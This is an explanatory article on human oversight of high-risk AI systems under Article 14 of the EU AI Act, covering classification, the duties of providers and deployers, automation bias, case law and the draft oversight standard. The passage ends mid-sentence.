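# Human oversight of high-risk AI systems under Article 14 of the EU AI Act

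## Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Article 14 requires companies to build high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while in use. The stated aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, in particular the risks that remain once a system meets the Act's other requirements.

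The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some degree of autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. This covers large language models as well as much simpler tools, such as a credit-scoring model trained on past loans. How strict the rules are depends mostly on the system's purpose. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview page describes four levels of risk. The Act bans nine practices, including social scoring. It allows high-risk systems but places its heaviest requirements on them. Some other systems, such as chatbots, are subject only to disclosure duties, and the Act sets no rules for most AI. Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems.

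### How a system becomes high-risk

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) set out two routes to high-risk classification. Under the product safety route, an AI system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product, or is itself a product, covered by the EU product laws listed in Annex I of the Act, and if those laws require an outside body to assess the product. The Commission's usual example is AI in robot-assisted surgery.

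An AI system can also be high-risk because of its intended use. Annex III lists particular uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. A system intended for one of these uses, such as sorting CVs for a recruiter, is normally high-risk.

Whether a system is classified as high-risk depends on its "intended purpose", which means the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. A provider can't avoid the classification merely by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service. If it markets a general-purpose system for all uses and its advertising promotes high-risk ones, the Commission would treat the system as high-risk despite the exclusion.

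The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, amended the Act in July 2026 and narrowed the product route. It limits safety components to systems whose intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to people or property, so a feature that only adds convenience or improves performance no longer qualifies. The Omnibus also removed machinery from the products that the Act governs directly. The Commission must instead add matching requirements, including human oversight, to machinery law, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

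### Provider, deployer and overseer

Suppose a software company develops a CV-sorting tool and a supermarket chain uses it to choose whom to interview. The software company is the provider because it develops the system and puts it on the market under its own name. The chain is the deployer because it uses the system under its own authority. The overseer is the natural person to whom the deployer assigns oversight, perhaps a personnel officer who reads the ranking before the chain invites or rejects anyone.

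A deployer does not have to control the technology. In its guidelines on the Act's transparency rules, quoted in Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026), the Commission ties the role to responsibility for the decision to deploy a system and for how it is used. A deployer can also take on the provider's obligations if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or repurposes a system that was not high-risk for a high-risk use.

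The Act divides oversight between the provider, which builds some measures into the system, and the deployer, which puts in place others that the provider has identified. Whether these measures prevent harm depends a good deal on the overseer. Article 14 names automation bias as one way overseers can fail, and defines it as the tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying" on a system's output (consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page). For example, a personnel officer shows automation bias by no longer reading CVs because the system's ranking has usually looked sensible.

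Overseers do two different jobs. A personnel officer who reviews an AI system's recommendations takes part in each decision, and nothing happens until she acts. Specialists call this having a human "in the loop". An operator at a water company who watches an AI system regulate the pressure in the pipes is "on the loop", because the system acts by itself unless the operator steps in. A careless personnel officer approves a bad recommendation she was given to review, while a careless operator doesn't notice that the system needs to be stopped.

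Article 14 covers both making decisions with a system's output and supervising a system while it runs, though it doesn't label either role. Its warning about automation bias applies especially to systems that provide information or recommendations for human decisions. Its provision for a stop function makes most sense for a system that is already running. The article itself requires human confirmation before the deployer acts on an output only for remote biometric identification, in which software identifies people at a distance by comparing them with a database. Two people must confirm the output, with some exceptions.

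### Where Article 14 came from

The loop vocabulary was in use in Brussels well before the Act. In April 2019 the Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI published its voluntary *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which listed human agency and oversight first among seven requirements. The group described human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop arrangements, along with a "human-in-command" who decides whether and when to use a system. It also acknowledged that human intervention in every decision cycle is often neither possible nor desirable, which helps to explain why the Act does not require it in all cases.

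In April 2021, the Commission proposed making the idea a legal duty. The proposal's Article 14 already had most of its present structure, but Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, changed some of the wording. The proposal called for overseers to "fully understand" a system's capacities and limitations, while the final text calls for them to "properly understand" the relevant ones. The change was sensible because hardly anybody could have met a duty of full understanding. According to the Commission's own overview of the Act, it is often impossible to find out why an AI system reached a particular decision. The legislators also added that a stop function must bring the system to a halt in a safe state, and that the two people who check a biometric identification must do so separately. The final Act was published in the EU's Official Journal on 12 July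 2024, according to the European Parliament's research note *AI Act* (2025).

### When the duties start

Nobody has to comply with Article 14 yet. Its duties were due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, such as the CV-sorting tool, and from 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems, such as surgical AI.

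The legislators attributed the delay to the late arrival of both the technical standards that providers were supposed to follow and the national authorities that were supposed to supervise them. As The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out, the new dates do not depend on the standards being ready, so further delay would require another change in the law.

The amended Article 111(2) (Official Journal text, EUR-Lex) limits how the Act applies to high-risk systems that reach the market or go into service before the relevant start date. The Act applies to their operators, including deployers as well as providers, only if the design changes significantly from that date on. A recital (one of the numbered explanations that precede the articles) adds that this test applies to a type and model rather than to each copy, so one lawful sale before the start date is enough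 to extend this exemption to later copies of the same design.

If the software company first sells its CV-sorting tool in November 2027 and leaves the design unchanged, it could still be selling new copies in 2030. As the text reads, neither the company nor the private employers who buy the tool would owe any of the high-risk duties, including oversight. Vendors revise software constantly, which limits this gap, but routine updates would probably not end the exemption. Recital 177 of the original Act equates a significant change with a "substantial modification", roughly one that the provider had not planned for and that affects the system's compliance or purpose.

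Public authorities have a deadline regardless. Where a high-risk system is intended for their use, both provider and deployer must comply by 2 August 2030, even if nobody has touched the design. A separate rule covers AI components of the EU's own large-scale databases, such as those for visas and border control. If these were in service before 2 August 2027, they have until the end of 2030. (The Commission's draft guidelines still give 2 August 2026 as the general cut-off for older systems. The Omnibus has overtaken that date.)

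### Does adding a human change the classification?

According to the draft classification guidelines that the Commission published on 19 May 2026, a provider cannot avoid the high-risk category by promising that a person will always make the final decision. The Legal 500 describes human oversight as a compliance requirement, not a criterion for classification, while the Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) notes that the type of human involvement may still be relevant. Both are right because they describe different steps of the same test.

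The first step is to determine whether the system's intended purpose falls within Annex III. The Commission reasons that human involvement has no effect at this step because it cannot change what the system is for, so a tool intended to sort CVs has the same purpose whether or not somebody checks the result.

The next step is an exemption in Article 6(3) for systems that do not materially influence a decision. A provider can claim it in any of four situations:

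- The system performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by the grade applied for.
- It improves the result of work that a human has already completed.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review.
- It performs a task that is merely preparatory to an assessment.

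A system can never use the exemption if it profiles people, meaning that it uses personal data to evaluate things like their reliability or performance at work. This rule alone will exclude many recruitment and credit tools.

At this step, the human's role can serve as evidence. For example, if officials complete their assessment before the system runs, this helps show that it only refines finished work. However, the provider cannot exempt a system "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement".

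The draft's general rules on human involvement and preparatory tasks depend on the kind of output a system produces, not on whether a human has real power to overturn it. In a benefits office, for example, a system that shows a caseworker the relevant legal provisions and internal guidelines may be preparatory. A system that produces a specific recommendation or evaluation of the case plays a decisive role in the Commission's view, and the draft makes no exception for a caseworker who is free to reject the recommendation.

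The quality of human review does matter under the exemption for systems that detect decision-making patterns. The Commission wants this review to be "meaningful and comprehensive" and to re-examine the factors considered in the first human assessment. But the exemption covers systems that compare finished decisions with earlier ones, so a provider whose system recommends outcomes in live cases cannot rely on it.

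The Commission's position seems right, given the purpose of Article 14. If a human's formal power to say no were enough to remove a system's high-risk status, a provider could escape the duty to make oversight effective by showing only that some oversight existed. The systems most exposed to automation bias, those that advise a human who then decides, would lose high-risk status most easily.

In the draft, the Commission also treats several AI components as one system when they together influence an individual decision, even if some would qualify for the exemption on their own. Providers therefore cannot obtain the exemption by splitting a system into components. The rule expressly covers agentic systems, in which AI components coordinate through linked actions.

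The Commission had not adopted the guidelines by 20 November 2026, according to The Legal 500, after a consultation that closed in July. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a vendor's guide, reports a promise to adopt them by the end of the year. They will not be binding even once adopted, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. For now, providers classify their own systems. A provider that claims the exemption must document its reasoning before the system goes on the market and register the system in an EU database. National authorities can ask to see the assessment.

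### Fines and enforcers

The maximum fine for breaching the oversight duties is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €60 million. For small and medium-sized firms, and for the slightly larger "small mid-caps", the maximum is the lower of the two figures, which is €300,000 for a firm with a turnover of €10 million. The maximum for breaking one of the Act's bans rises to €35 million or 7%. The Act fines operators, and an employee who serves as overseer is not an operator, so she cannot be fined under the Act for missing an error.

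National market surveillance authorities do most of the enforcement. The Omnibus gives the AI Office, a body within the Commission, exclusive charge of two groups of systems. The first is systems built on a general-purpose AI model where the same company or corporate group developed both the model and the system, with exceptions that include AI in Annex I products, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice. The second is systems that form part of very large online platforms or search engines. For these systems, the AI Office can inspect premises, demand access and explanations, and impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day a company fails to comply.

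Different authorities can supervise the same system. If the developer of a large language model also sells a recruitment tool built on it, the AI Office checks whether the developer designed the tool for effective oversight, while a national authority checks whether a supermarket chain that bought the tool has assigned a suitable overseer. The European Data Protection Supervisor covers the EU's own institutions. Article 99(8) lets each member state decide whether and to what extent its public bodies can be fined.

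## What Article 14 requires, duty by duty

Article 14(1) requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Providers must include suitable "human-machine interface tools", such as screens, alerts and controls that let an overseer monitor the system and intervene. Paragraphs 2 to 4 cover the purpose of oversight, the measures that achieve it and what the overseer should be able to do.

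The duty concerns what the design makes possible, so a provider can comply even if a careless deployer later ignores every alert, and can breach the duty before anything has gone wrong. The Act does not define "effectively", so its meaning is less clear. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) define an overseer as someone who is systematically prepared to monitor a system and in a position to intervene, so as to reduce its risks substantially. They acknowledge that it is difficult to say how much reduction is enough without an objective measure of "safe enough".

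Suppose a public office buys a system that reads each claim for income support, with its payslips and bank statements, and recommends granting or refusing it. A caseworker sees the recommendation and makes the decision. The system is high-risk because Annex III covers tools that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits.

### Risks that remain after other safeguards

Paragraph 2 directs oversight especially at the risks that persist despite the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists those requirements as risk management, data governance, technical documentation, record keeping, transparency, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

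Article 9, on risk management, sets an order of priority for dealing with risks. According to the European Commission's *Article 9* page, the provider must first eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible. It then adds controls, where appropriate, for the risks it cannot eliminate, and gives deployers information and, if needed, training. Any remaining risk must be one the provider judges acceptable. If the benefits system misreads scanned payslips, for example, the provider should improve the reading or make the system flag illegible pages, rather than just tell caseworkers to look out for errors.

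Paragraph 2 also covers "reasonably foreseeable misuse". A provider can foresee that an office with a backlog will start sending out refusals nobody has read, so it has to design against that.

Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. If a benefits office allows its caseworkers four minutes per claim, the provider can't give them more time. But the provider must consider the training it can expect the deployer's staff to have and the context in which they will probably use the system. If short reviews are normal in benefits offices, an oversight screen that takes twenty minutes to read is a bad design.

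Providers must also test their systems before sale, against metrics and thresholds fixed in advance. The tests must ensure compliance with all the requirements in the same section of the Act, including Article 14. This arguably obliges a provider to test whether real people can oversee the system, as well as how accurate the system is on its own.

### Built in or left to the deployer

Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures to be commensurate with the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. In the benefits office, the provider might build in a screen that shows the payslips next to the recommendation, if technically feasible. The provider might leave it to the office to assign a second caseworker to re-examine a sample of refusals every week, because software cannot assign staff.

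Recital 73, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, explains that oversight measures should, where appropriate, guarantee built-in limits that the system cannot override. For instance, the provider could build the system so that it cannot send a refusal letter until a caseworker has confirmed it. The recital also calls for mechanisms that help overseers decide "if, when and how to intervene", which requires more than an off switch.

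Paragraph 3 allows "either one or both" types of measure, so on its own it would let a provider build no oversight measures into the system and leave them all to the manual. That is hard to defend under Article 9, which ranks design ahead of information and training.

*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that the Act imposes only minimal obligations on deployers to implement the oversight measures that providers specify. Article 26(3) lends this some support, since it leaves deployers free to organise their own resources when they implement those measures. However, *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) points to Article 26(1), which obliges deployers to take appropriate technical and organisational measures to use a system according to its instructions. Article 13 requires those instructions to describe the oversight measures, so Article 26(1) makes the oversight measures binding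 on deployers.

How much the office must do therefore depends on how specific the provider's instructions are. If they tell the office to re-examine 5% of refusals every week, an authority can check whether it did, but an instruction to "ensure adequate review" leaves almost nothing to check. The provider also needs to find out what an office can manage. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns Article 14 into a list of questions for recruitment systems, including whether the measures left to the deployer are feasible and whether the provider and deployer keep exchanging feedback as new risks emerge.

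### The five abilities

Paragraph 4 lists what overseers must be able to do. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), works through the list in a non-binding guide whose examples include a system for granting aid to families.

Overseers must be able to understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations and to monitor its operation, including for anomalies. Suppose the provider trained the benefits system mainly on claims from people with a fixed monthly wage. The caseworker needs to know that the system is less reliable for a delivery rider whose income changes every week, though she doesn't need to know how the model works internally.

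Monitoring is harder for her. If an update raises the refusal rate for self-employed claimants from 20% to 35%, she will probably not notice, because she sees only her own cases and each refusal looks plausible by itself. Somebody has to see the totals to catch such a change. AESIA would show officials how accurate the system has been and how consistently it treats similar families. Baum and Laux recommend layers of oversight, in which she checks individual decisions and someone independent of her reviews the overall pattern.

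The provider must also enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. After three hundred sensible recommendations, the caseworker may approve the next one without opening the payslips, and is unlikely to remember a warning in the manual. AESIA suggests a "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately produces some wrong outputs, such as an amount that doesn't fit a family's income, so that the office can see whether staff catch them. The office would use this mode before launch and in training. AESIA would confine it to test environments, since a planted error in live use could lead to a wrong decision on a real claim. But staff who know that they are being tested are likely to be more alert than usual, so good results would not prove much about an ordinary working day.

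Interpreting the output is a separate ability from understanding the system. Suppose the screen shows "refuse, 0.82". The caseworker may take this to mean an 82% chance that the claimant is not entitled to support. If the provider trained the system on past decisions, the number is closer to the chance that the office would have refused a similar claim in the past, rightly or wrongly. AESIA recommends adapting explanations to each user's language and using counterfactuals, which show what would have changed the result, such as a monthly income €150 lower. A counterfactual helps the caseworker see what affected the result, but she still has to check the refusal against the law.

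Article 14 refers only to "available" interpretation tools and methods, so it does not clearly oblige a provider to develop new ones. Article 13 requires at least that the system be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately (European Commission, *Article 13*).

Overseers must also be able to decide, "in any particular situation", not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. In the benefits office, the caseworker might decide a claim without the system because the claimant has fled a violent partner and has no papers. She might run the system, disregard its recommendation as useless and assess the claim afresh. She might override it by entering "grant" where it recommended "refuse". Reversing an output is harder once it has taken effect, since the office may have to withdraw a letter and pay arrears. The provider can supply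 the controls for all this, but only the office can make it safe for her to use them. She lacks the authority to do so if her manager counts every override against her.

Finally, overseers must be able to intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it through a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The Act does not define a safe state. For a machine with moving parts, it often means standing still. But suppose a benefits office uses a system that both recommends decisions on claims and releases monthly payments, and a supervisor stops it because it has begun to recommend refusing valid claims. If the payments stop too, families unaffected by the fault may be unable to pay their rent. It would be better to stop new recommendations, continue existing payments and pass the waiting claims to caseworkers.

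Even continuing payments can cause harm. If the fault is overpayment, the office may later demand money back from people who have already spent it. The safe state depends on the fault, so the provider and the office have to work out the likely cases in advance.

AESIA calls for both a mechanism that deactivates the system immediately and a business continuity plan that restores the process the system supported. For the provider, this means separating recommendations from payments and keeping the files readable after a shutdown. The office must keep enough staff who can decide claims without the system. If it has let them all go, stopping the system may be too disruptive even if the stop function works perfectly.

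### What the provider tells the office, and what the office must do

Article 13 requires the provider to supply instructions that are "concise, complete, correct and clear". They must state the system's purpose, its expected accuracy and the known circumstances that could affect it, the foreseeable risks and the oversight measures. When appropriate, they must also give the system's performance for particular groups. This is how the office should learn about the system's weakness with irregular incomes. But the instructions must be comprehensible to deployers, which are organisations, so the office still has to make sure the information reaches its caseworkers.

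The office's own duties are in Article 26. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, a deployer must assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the system's operation and keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. It must also tell people that it is using a high-risk system to make, or help make, decisions about them.

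Article 26 also connects the override with the stop function. If the caseworker finds one bad recommendation, she can override it and keep using the system. If the office has reason to think the system may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay.

In *Exploring Article 14 of the EU AI Proposal*, Constantino (2022) criticised the Commission's original text for its lack of emphasis on overseers' responsibilities and doubted that it would succeed in public services such as police departments. Article 26(2) of the final Act meets part of this criticism by setting conditions for who may be an overseer, but the Act still places no duty on overseers themselves.

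If the office wrongly refuses the delivery rider's claim, who is responsible depends on what went wrong. If the provider knew that the system was weak with irregular incomes but left this out of the instructions, it has breached Article 13. If the instructions included it but nobody told the caseworker, the office's training was at fault. If she knew about it but had a target of sixty claims a day, the office has probably failed to support her. If she had good training and enough time but didn't bother to look, nobody may have breached the Act, even though the refusal was wrong.

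### How much the qualifying words take away

Paragraph 4 requires the provider to deliver the system in such a way that overseers "are enabled" to do five things, and only "as appropriate and proportionate". The provider does not have to ensure that overseers do any of them. A provider that wanted to do as little as possible could rely heavily on both phrases.

It could argue, for example, that a paragraph in the manual about automation bias enables caseworkers to remain aware of it, or that explaining each score would be disproportionately expensive. Some such arguments are reasonable. A tool that only makes recommendations may not need an elaborate stop function, because the caseworker can close the window and carry on.

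The article's structure limits the role of proportionality. Paragraph 4 applies "for the purpose of implementing paragraphs 1, 2 and 3", so what is proportionate should depend on the standards in those paragraphs. Paragraph 3 lists risk, autonomy and context, but not the provider's costs. Paragraph 1 requires that people can oversee the system effectively. If caseworkers cannot detect wrong refusals with the tools they have, it is hard to see how those tools could be appropriate, whatever they cost. This is the better reading of the text, but the duties do not yet apply, and no court can confirm it until someone brings a case under them.

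### Who answers for automation bias

The duty on automation bias is unusual because it makes a company answer for what happens in the mind of another organisation's employee. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) believe that Article 14 is the first rule of EU law to name a cognitive bias. It names only this one, and they found little in the legislative history to explain why. For instance, it does not mention algorithm aversion, the tendency to trust an algorithm less than a human even when the algorithm is more accurate.

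Laux and Ruschemeier compare the duty concerning automation bias with psychological research on what causes it. The provider controls the interface, the way it presents information and the instructions, but the bias also depends on the workload, much of the training and the working environment, which the deployer controls. Although the bias arises in the deployer's workplace, only the provider has an express duty concerning it. They trace this mismatch to European product safety law, which concentrates on those who provide the product.

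Their solution is to read Articles 14 and 26 together. If the legislators thought automation bias important enough to name, the competence, training and support a deployer owes its overseers should include help in guarding against it, where the deployer controls the causes. This seems right, because otherwise the provider would have to answer for sixty-claim days that it neither ordered nor knew about.

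They also argue that, because Article 14 requires effective oversight, a provider must assess whether its measures actually raise awareness of automation bias, rather than only notify overseers of it. In their view, the occurrence of the bias could be evidence that the provider failed. A pattern of cases would be stronger evidence than a single case. Even a well-trained caseworker with a good interface will sometimes approve a bad recommendation because she trusts the system too much, so one lapse doesn't show that the provider did anything wrong.

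Proving that a caseworker over-relied on the system is difficult. Even if the rider shows on appeal that the refusal was wrong, the caseworker may have misread a payslip or misunderstood the rules instead. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a single decision will rarely be enough proof, and that re-enacting an office's work as an experiment would probably cost too much. They also considered standardised psychological tests, but none exists for automation bias. The best-known comparable test, the Implicit Association Test for unconscious prejudice, remains controversial as a predictor of behaviour.

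That leaves expert testimony about the conditions of oversight. An expert could examine what the office told its caseworkers about automation bias and use time stamps to see how long they spent on each claim. If a caseworker accepted all 400 recommendations in a month, in an average of 40 seconds each, and a later check found 30 obvious errors among them, that would be strong evidence of inadequate oversight. The expert would need a record of both the recommendation and the final decision, which AESIA advises keeping. Six months of logs, the minimum under Article 26, may not be enough if the appeal takes a year to reach a hearing.

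An expert must also know what the right decision would have been. Laux and Ruschemeier give an example from recruitment, in which a provider treats a system as fair if it selects minority candidates at 80% or more of the rate for the most successful group. The system picks three of ten women and four of ten men. The ratio is 75%, so it fails the provider's test, but it would have passed if it had picked one more woman. A personnel officer might reasonably see no unfairness in such small numbers, and EU discrimination law does not bind her to the provider's threshold. The right decision is often easier to identify in benefits claims, because legislation fixes who is entitled, but it is harder to identify where the rules leave room for judgement, as with payments for exceptional hardship.

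Efforts to counter automation bias can go too far. A provider that fears a fine could display so many warnings about its own system that caseworkers start to override correct recommendations. In a benefits office, this can mean refusing people whom the system correctly recommended for support. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the Act's focus on automation bias may reflect a choice to tolerate human mistakes as long as humans make the decisions. If so, the choice fits badly with Article 14's stated aim of reducing risks to people.

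The automation bias duty also has a gap. A provider that validly claims the Article 6(3) exemption for systems that do not materially influence decisions has no obligations under Article 14, even though people may still over-rely on its system. Laux and Ruschemeier propose requiring providers to check whether their safeguards meet the automation bias duty before they can claim the exemption.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

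The benefits office already faces another rule about human involvement. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, restricts fully automated decisions about people. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum on constitutional law, it applies when a decision about an individual is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. Refusing someone income support plainly has such effects.

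An organisation may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract, if the person has given explicit consent, or if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards. A public office would most likely rely on authorisation by law.

Article 14 regulates how a provider designs a product and does not prohibit fully automated decisions. The wording of Article 22 of the GDPR, by contrast, seems to require a person in the loop, whom Baum and Laux compare to a gate that every decision must pass through. They place the overseer under Article 14 on the loop and compare her to a switch, because she can intervene when necessary but does not have to handle every decision. In their view, an attentive overseer of this kind may protect claimants better than a caseworker who clicks "approve" on everything.

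In the benefits office, the caseworker takes part in the process that produces decisions, and the Act also expects her to watch that process critically. Baum and Laux regard this as a conflict that an office should arrange its work to avoid, for example by having somebody else review the pattern of decisions. They do not claim to be interpreting the Act's terms, and Article 14 covers both roles.

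The office can't assume that complying with Article 14 also satisfies Article 22 of the GDPR. The EU's data protection authorities suggested in 2021 that qualified human oversight could ensure respect for Article 22. Laux and Ruschemeier disagree, arguing that a decision may count as automated even if the provider and deployer have done everything that Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act require to make the overseer aware of automation bias. They rely mainly on a judgment about credit scores.

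### What courts have required of human involvement

SCHUFA is a German credit agency that supplies lenders with scores for how likely people are to repay their debts. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case, the EU Court of Justice had to decide whether the score itself could be an automated decision when a bank decided on the loan. The Court held that it could, even with bank staff involved, if the bank "draws strongly" on the score. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the finding behind the ruling, that an insufficient score led "in almost all cases" to refusal.

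MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* explains that the Court sent the case back to the German court to establish whether the score had played a determining role in this refusal and, if so, whether an exception applied.

For the benefits office, the judgment suggests that a recommendation may itself be the decision if caseworkers nearly always follow it. The analogy is imperfect because SCHUFA and the bank were separate companies, while the office both runs the system and decides the claim. Relying on how often staff agree with a system is also a problem. If the benefits system is right 98% of the time, a conscientious caseworker will follow it almost as often as one who never opens a file. To tell them apart, a court has to look at how they review claims.

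In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in a case brought by Uber drivers whose accounts the company had deactivated over suspected fraud, which its software had helped to detect. Uber argued that employees had made the decisions. The court found that Uber had not shown the human involvement to be much more than symbolic, and it treated the deactivations as automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR. The ruling does not bind courts in other countries, but it suggests that the gap between the GDPR and the AI Act is narrower than Baum and Laux infer from the wording of Article 22, which they take to require only a human presence.

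The EU Court of Justice had already considered human review of opaque systems in *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022), known as Ligue des droits humains. The case concerned an EU directive under which authorities check air passengers' booking data against databases and "pre-determined" criteria to find people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. The Court held that criteria are not pre-determined if a self-learning system can change them, or the weight it gives them, without human intervention or review. *A Directive altered beyond recognition* notes that the Court also referred to the opacity of AI. The Court was concerned that it might be impossible to find out why a program had produced a match, which could deprive the passenger of an effective remedy in court.

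The directive already required staff to review every match individually by non-automated means, but the Court did not consider this sufficient on its own. According to *Regulating algorithmic discrimination through adjudication*, the Court identified risks of discrimination in both the manual review and the automated processing, and it required clear, objective criteria for the reviewers to apply.

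According to a 2023 commentary on Verfassungsblog, the exact scope of the ruling's ban on self-learning systems is debatable, but the Court insists on meaningful human intervention in predictive policing. The ban depends on the word "pre-determined", which has no equivalent in Article 14. The AI Act permits systems that keep learning after sale, and Article 13 requires the provider to describe in the instructions any changes it planned in advance.

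The Court's concern about opacity applies more easily to the benefits office. If the caseworker cannot find out why the system recommended refusing the delivery rider's claim, she can still assess it from the documents if she has the time and skill. If she merely confirms the recommendation, the rider will receive a refusal with a person's name on it but no reasons he could challenge.

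## Standards and official guidance on compliance

Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must assess whether it meets Article 14 and the Act's other requirements, and keep technical documentation to support that assessment. Article 43 lets providers of most Annex III systems do the assessment without an outside body. For example, a company can start selling a benefits system without outside confirmation that caseworkers can oversee it effectively.

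The company still needs evidence of compliance in case an authority asks for it. Eventually it should be able to follow a harmonised standard on human oversight. Until then, it has to make its own case that it complies, using non-binding guidance and researchers' checklists.

### What a harmonised standard does for a provider

CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards organisations, write the harmonised standards for the AI Act at the European Commission's request. Their joint AI committee, JTC 21, includes experts from industry, academia and civil society. Once the Commission has approved a standard and cited it in the Official Journal, authorities must presume that a system built to it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The Commission describes this presumption of conformity as a shift in the burden of proof, because the authority then has to disprove compliance.

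If an authority investigates the benefits system after a run of wrong refusals, the provider has to explain why its screens and alerts were good enough, unless it can show that it followed the relevant clauses of a standard. If it can, the authority has to prove that the system fell short of Article 14 anyway. The presumption does not cover whether the office chose a competent overseer or gave her enough time.

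Providers don't have to use harmonised standards. But under Article 43, the provider of a remote biometric identification system may assess the system itself before sale only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications, the Commission's substitute for them. Otherwise, an outside body must assess the system.

The Commission has cited its first AI Act standard, EN 18286, according to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026). The standard covers quality management systems, which are a provider's internal procedures for keeping its products compliant. It gives a presumption of conformity with Article 17 only, so a provider that follows it still has to prove that people can oversee its system.

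### The draft standard on human oversight

The standard meant for Article 14 is still a draft, prEN 18229-3. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* reproduces its published scope, which covers terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for human oversight. The draft is mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. It is not specific to any sector, so it has to suit both a CV-sorting tool and software that regulates water pressure.

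The requirements are not freely available. DIN, Germany's standards body, sells the draft from €105.20 but publishes the table of contents for free (DIN, *AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). The headings show what the committee wants to regulate, but not how strictly.

The main clause starts with risk management, with headings on identifying risk scenarios, a "reaction timeframe", selecting measures, and overload and conflict. Another heading is "Technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention", so the committee evidently expects some systems to act too fast for a person to step in. Readers need the paid text to find out whether the provider must then build in automatic limits, rely on later review or keep the system off the market.

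The draft then sorts oversight measures into retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. In the benefits office, these could be a weekly check of past refusals, a warning about an illegible payslip, and a supervisor who watches the refusal rate. None of the three headings includes approving each output before it takes effect, which is the caseworker's job. The draft may deal with this elsewhere, and does so at least for remote biometric identification, where one heading refers to technically preventing "unreviewed identification outputs".

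Another heading covers the conditions for leaving measures to the deployer, and a further one covers "limitations on residual risk". If the text matches these headings, a provider could not move all its oversight measures into the manual, although Article 14(3), read alone, seems to allow this. There are also separate functional requirements for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output and for moving the system to a safe state.

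The draft has one subclause on awareness of automation bias and one on testing for it. The testing subclause goes further than the wording of Article 14, which mentions only awareness. It could be the most useful part of the standard, given that Laux and Ruschemeier found no standardised psychological test for the bias. But the two subclauses together take up less than a page, compared with about two pages for biometric identification. That leaves little room to specify how many people a provider must test, on what cases, and how many errors those people may miss.

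### What remains before citation

BSI, the British standards body, issued the draft on 30 July 2026 (BSI, *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026) and invited comments through an online portal. In Germany, DIN published it on 7 August and took comments until 7 October.

The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025) describes the later stages of standardisation. The committee meets to resolve comments on the draft, which then goes to final validation. After CEN and CENELEC publish the standard, the Commission reviews its substance and decides whether to cite it. The presumption of conformity applies only once the standard is cited.

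The schedule is tight because the duties for Annex III systems start about fourteen months after the German comment period closed. The committee has also reorganised the work more than once. In December 2025, AESIA expected one part of the standard to cover logging, transparency and human oversight. By March 2026, the Serbian standards body listed a Part 3 on transparency and human oversight (ISS, 2026), and by July Part 3 covered only human oversight.

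European standards take six years on average to develop, and the Commission wants to cut this to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). The October 2026 proposal would also clarify when the Commission can use common specifications as a back-up. If the human oversight standard is late, common specifications are the obvious alternative for providers to follow.

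DIN's *Information technology* records that an international counterpart, ISO/IEC 42105, is also in draft. The standard could help a provider design oversight, but following it would not by itself create a presumption of conformity with the Act.

### AESIA's method

Article 96 of the Act tells the Commission to write guidelines on applying the high-risk requirements, including Article 14. The draft guidelines of May 2026 deal with classification, so they are little help to a provider trying to prove that oversight works. AESIA wrote its guide to fill the gap until standards arrive, drawing on a Spanish pilot in which companies tried out the Act's requirements. AESIA groups the work into five measures:

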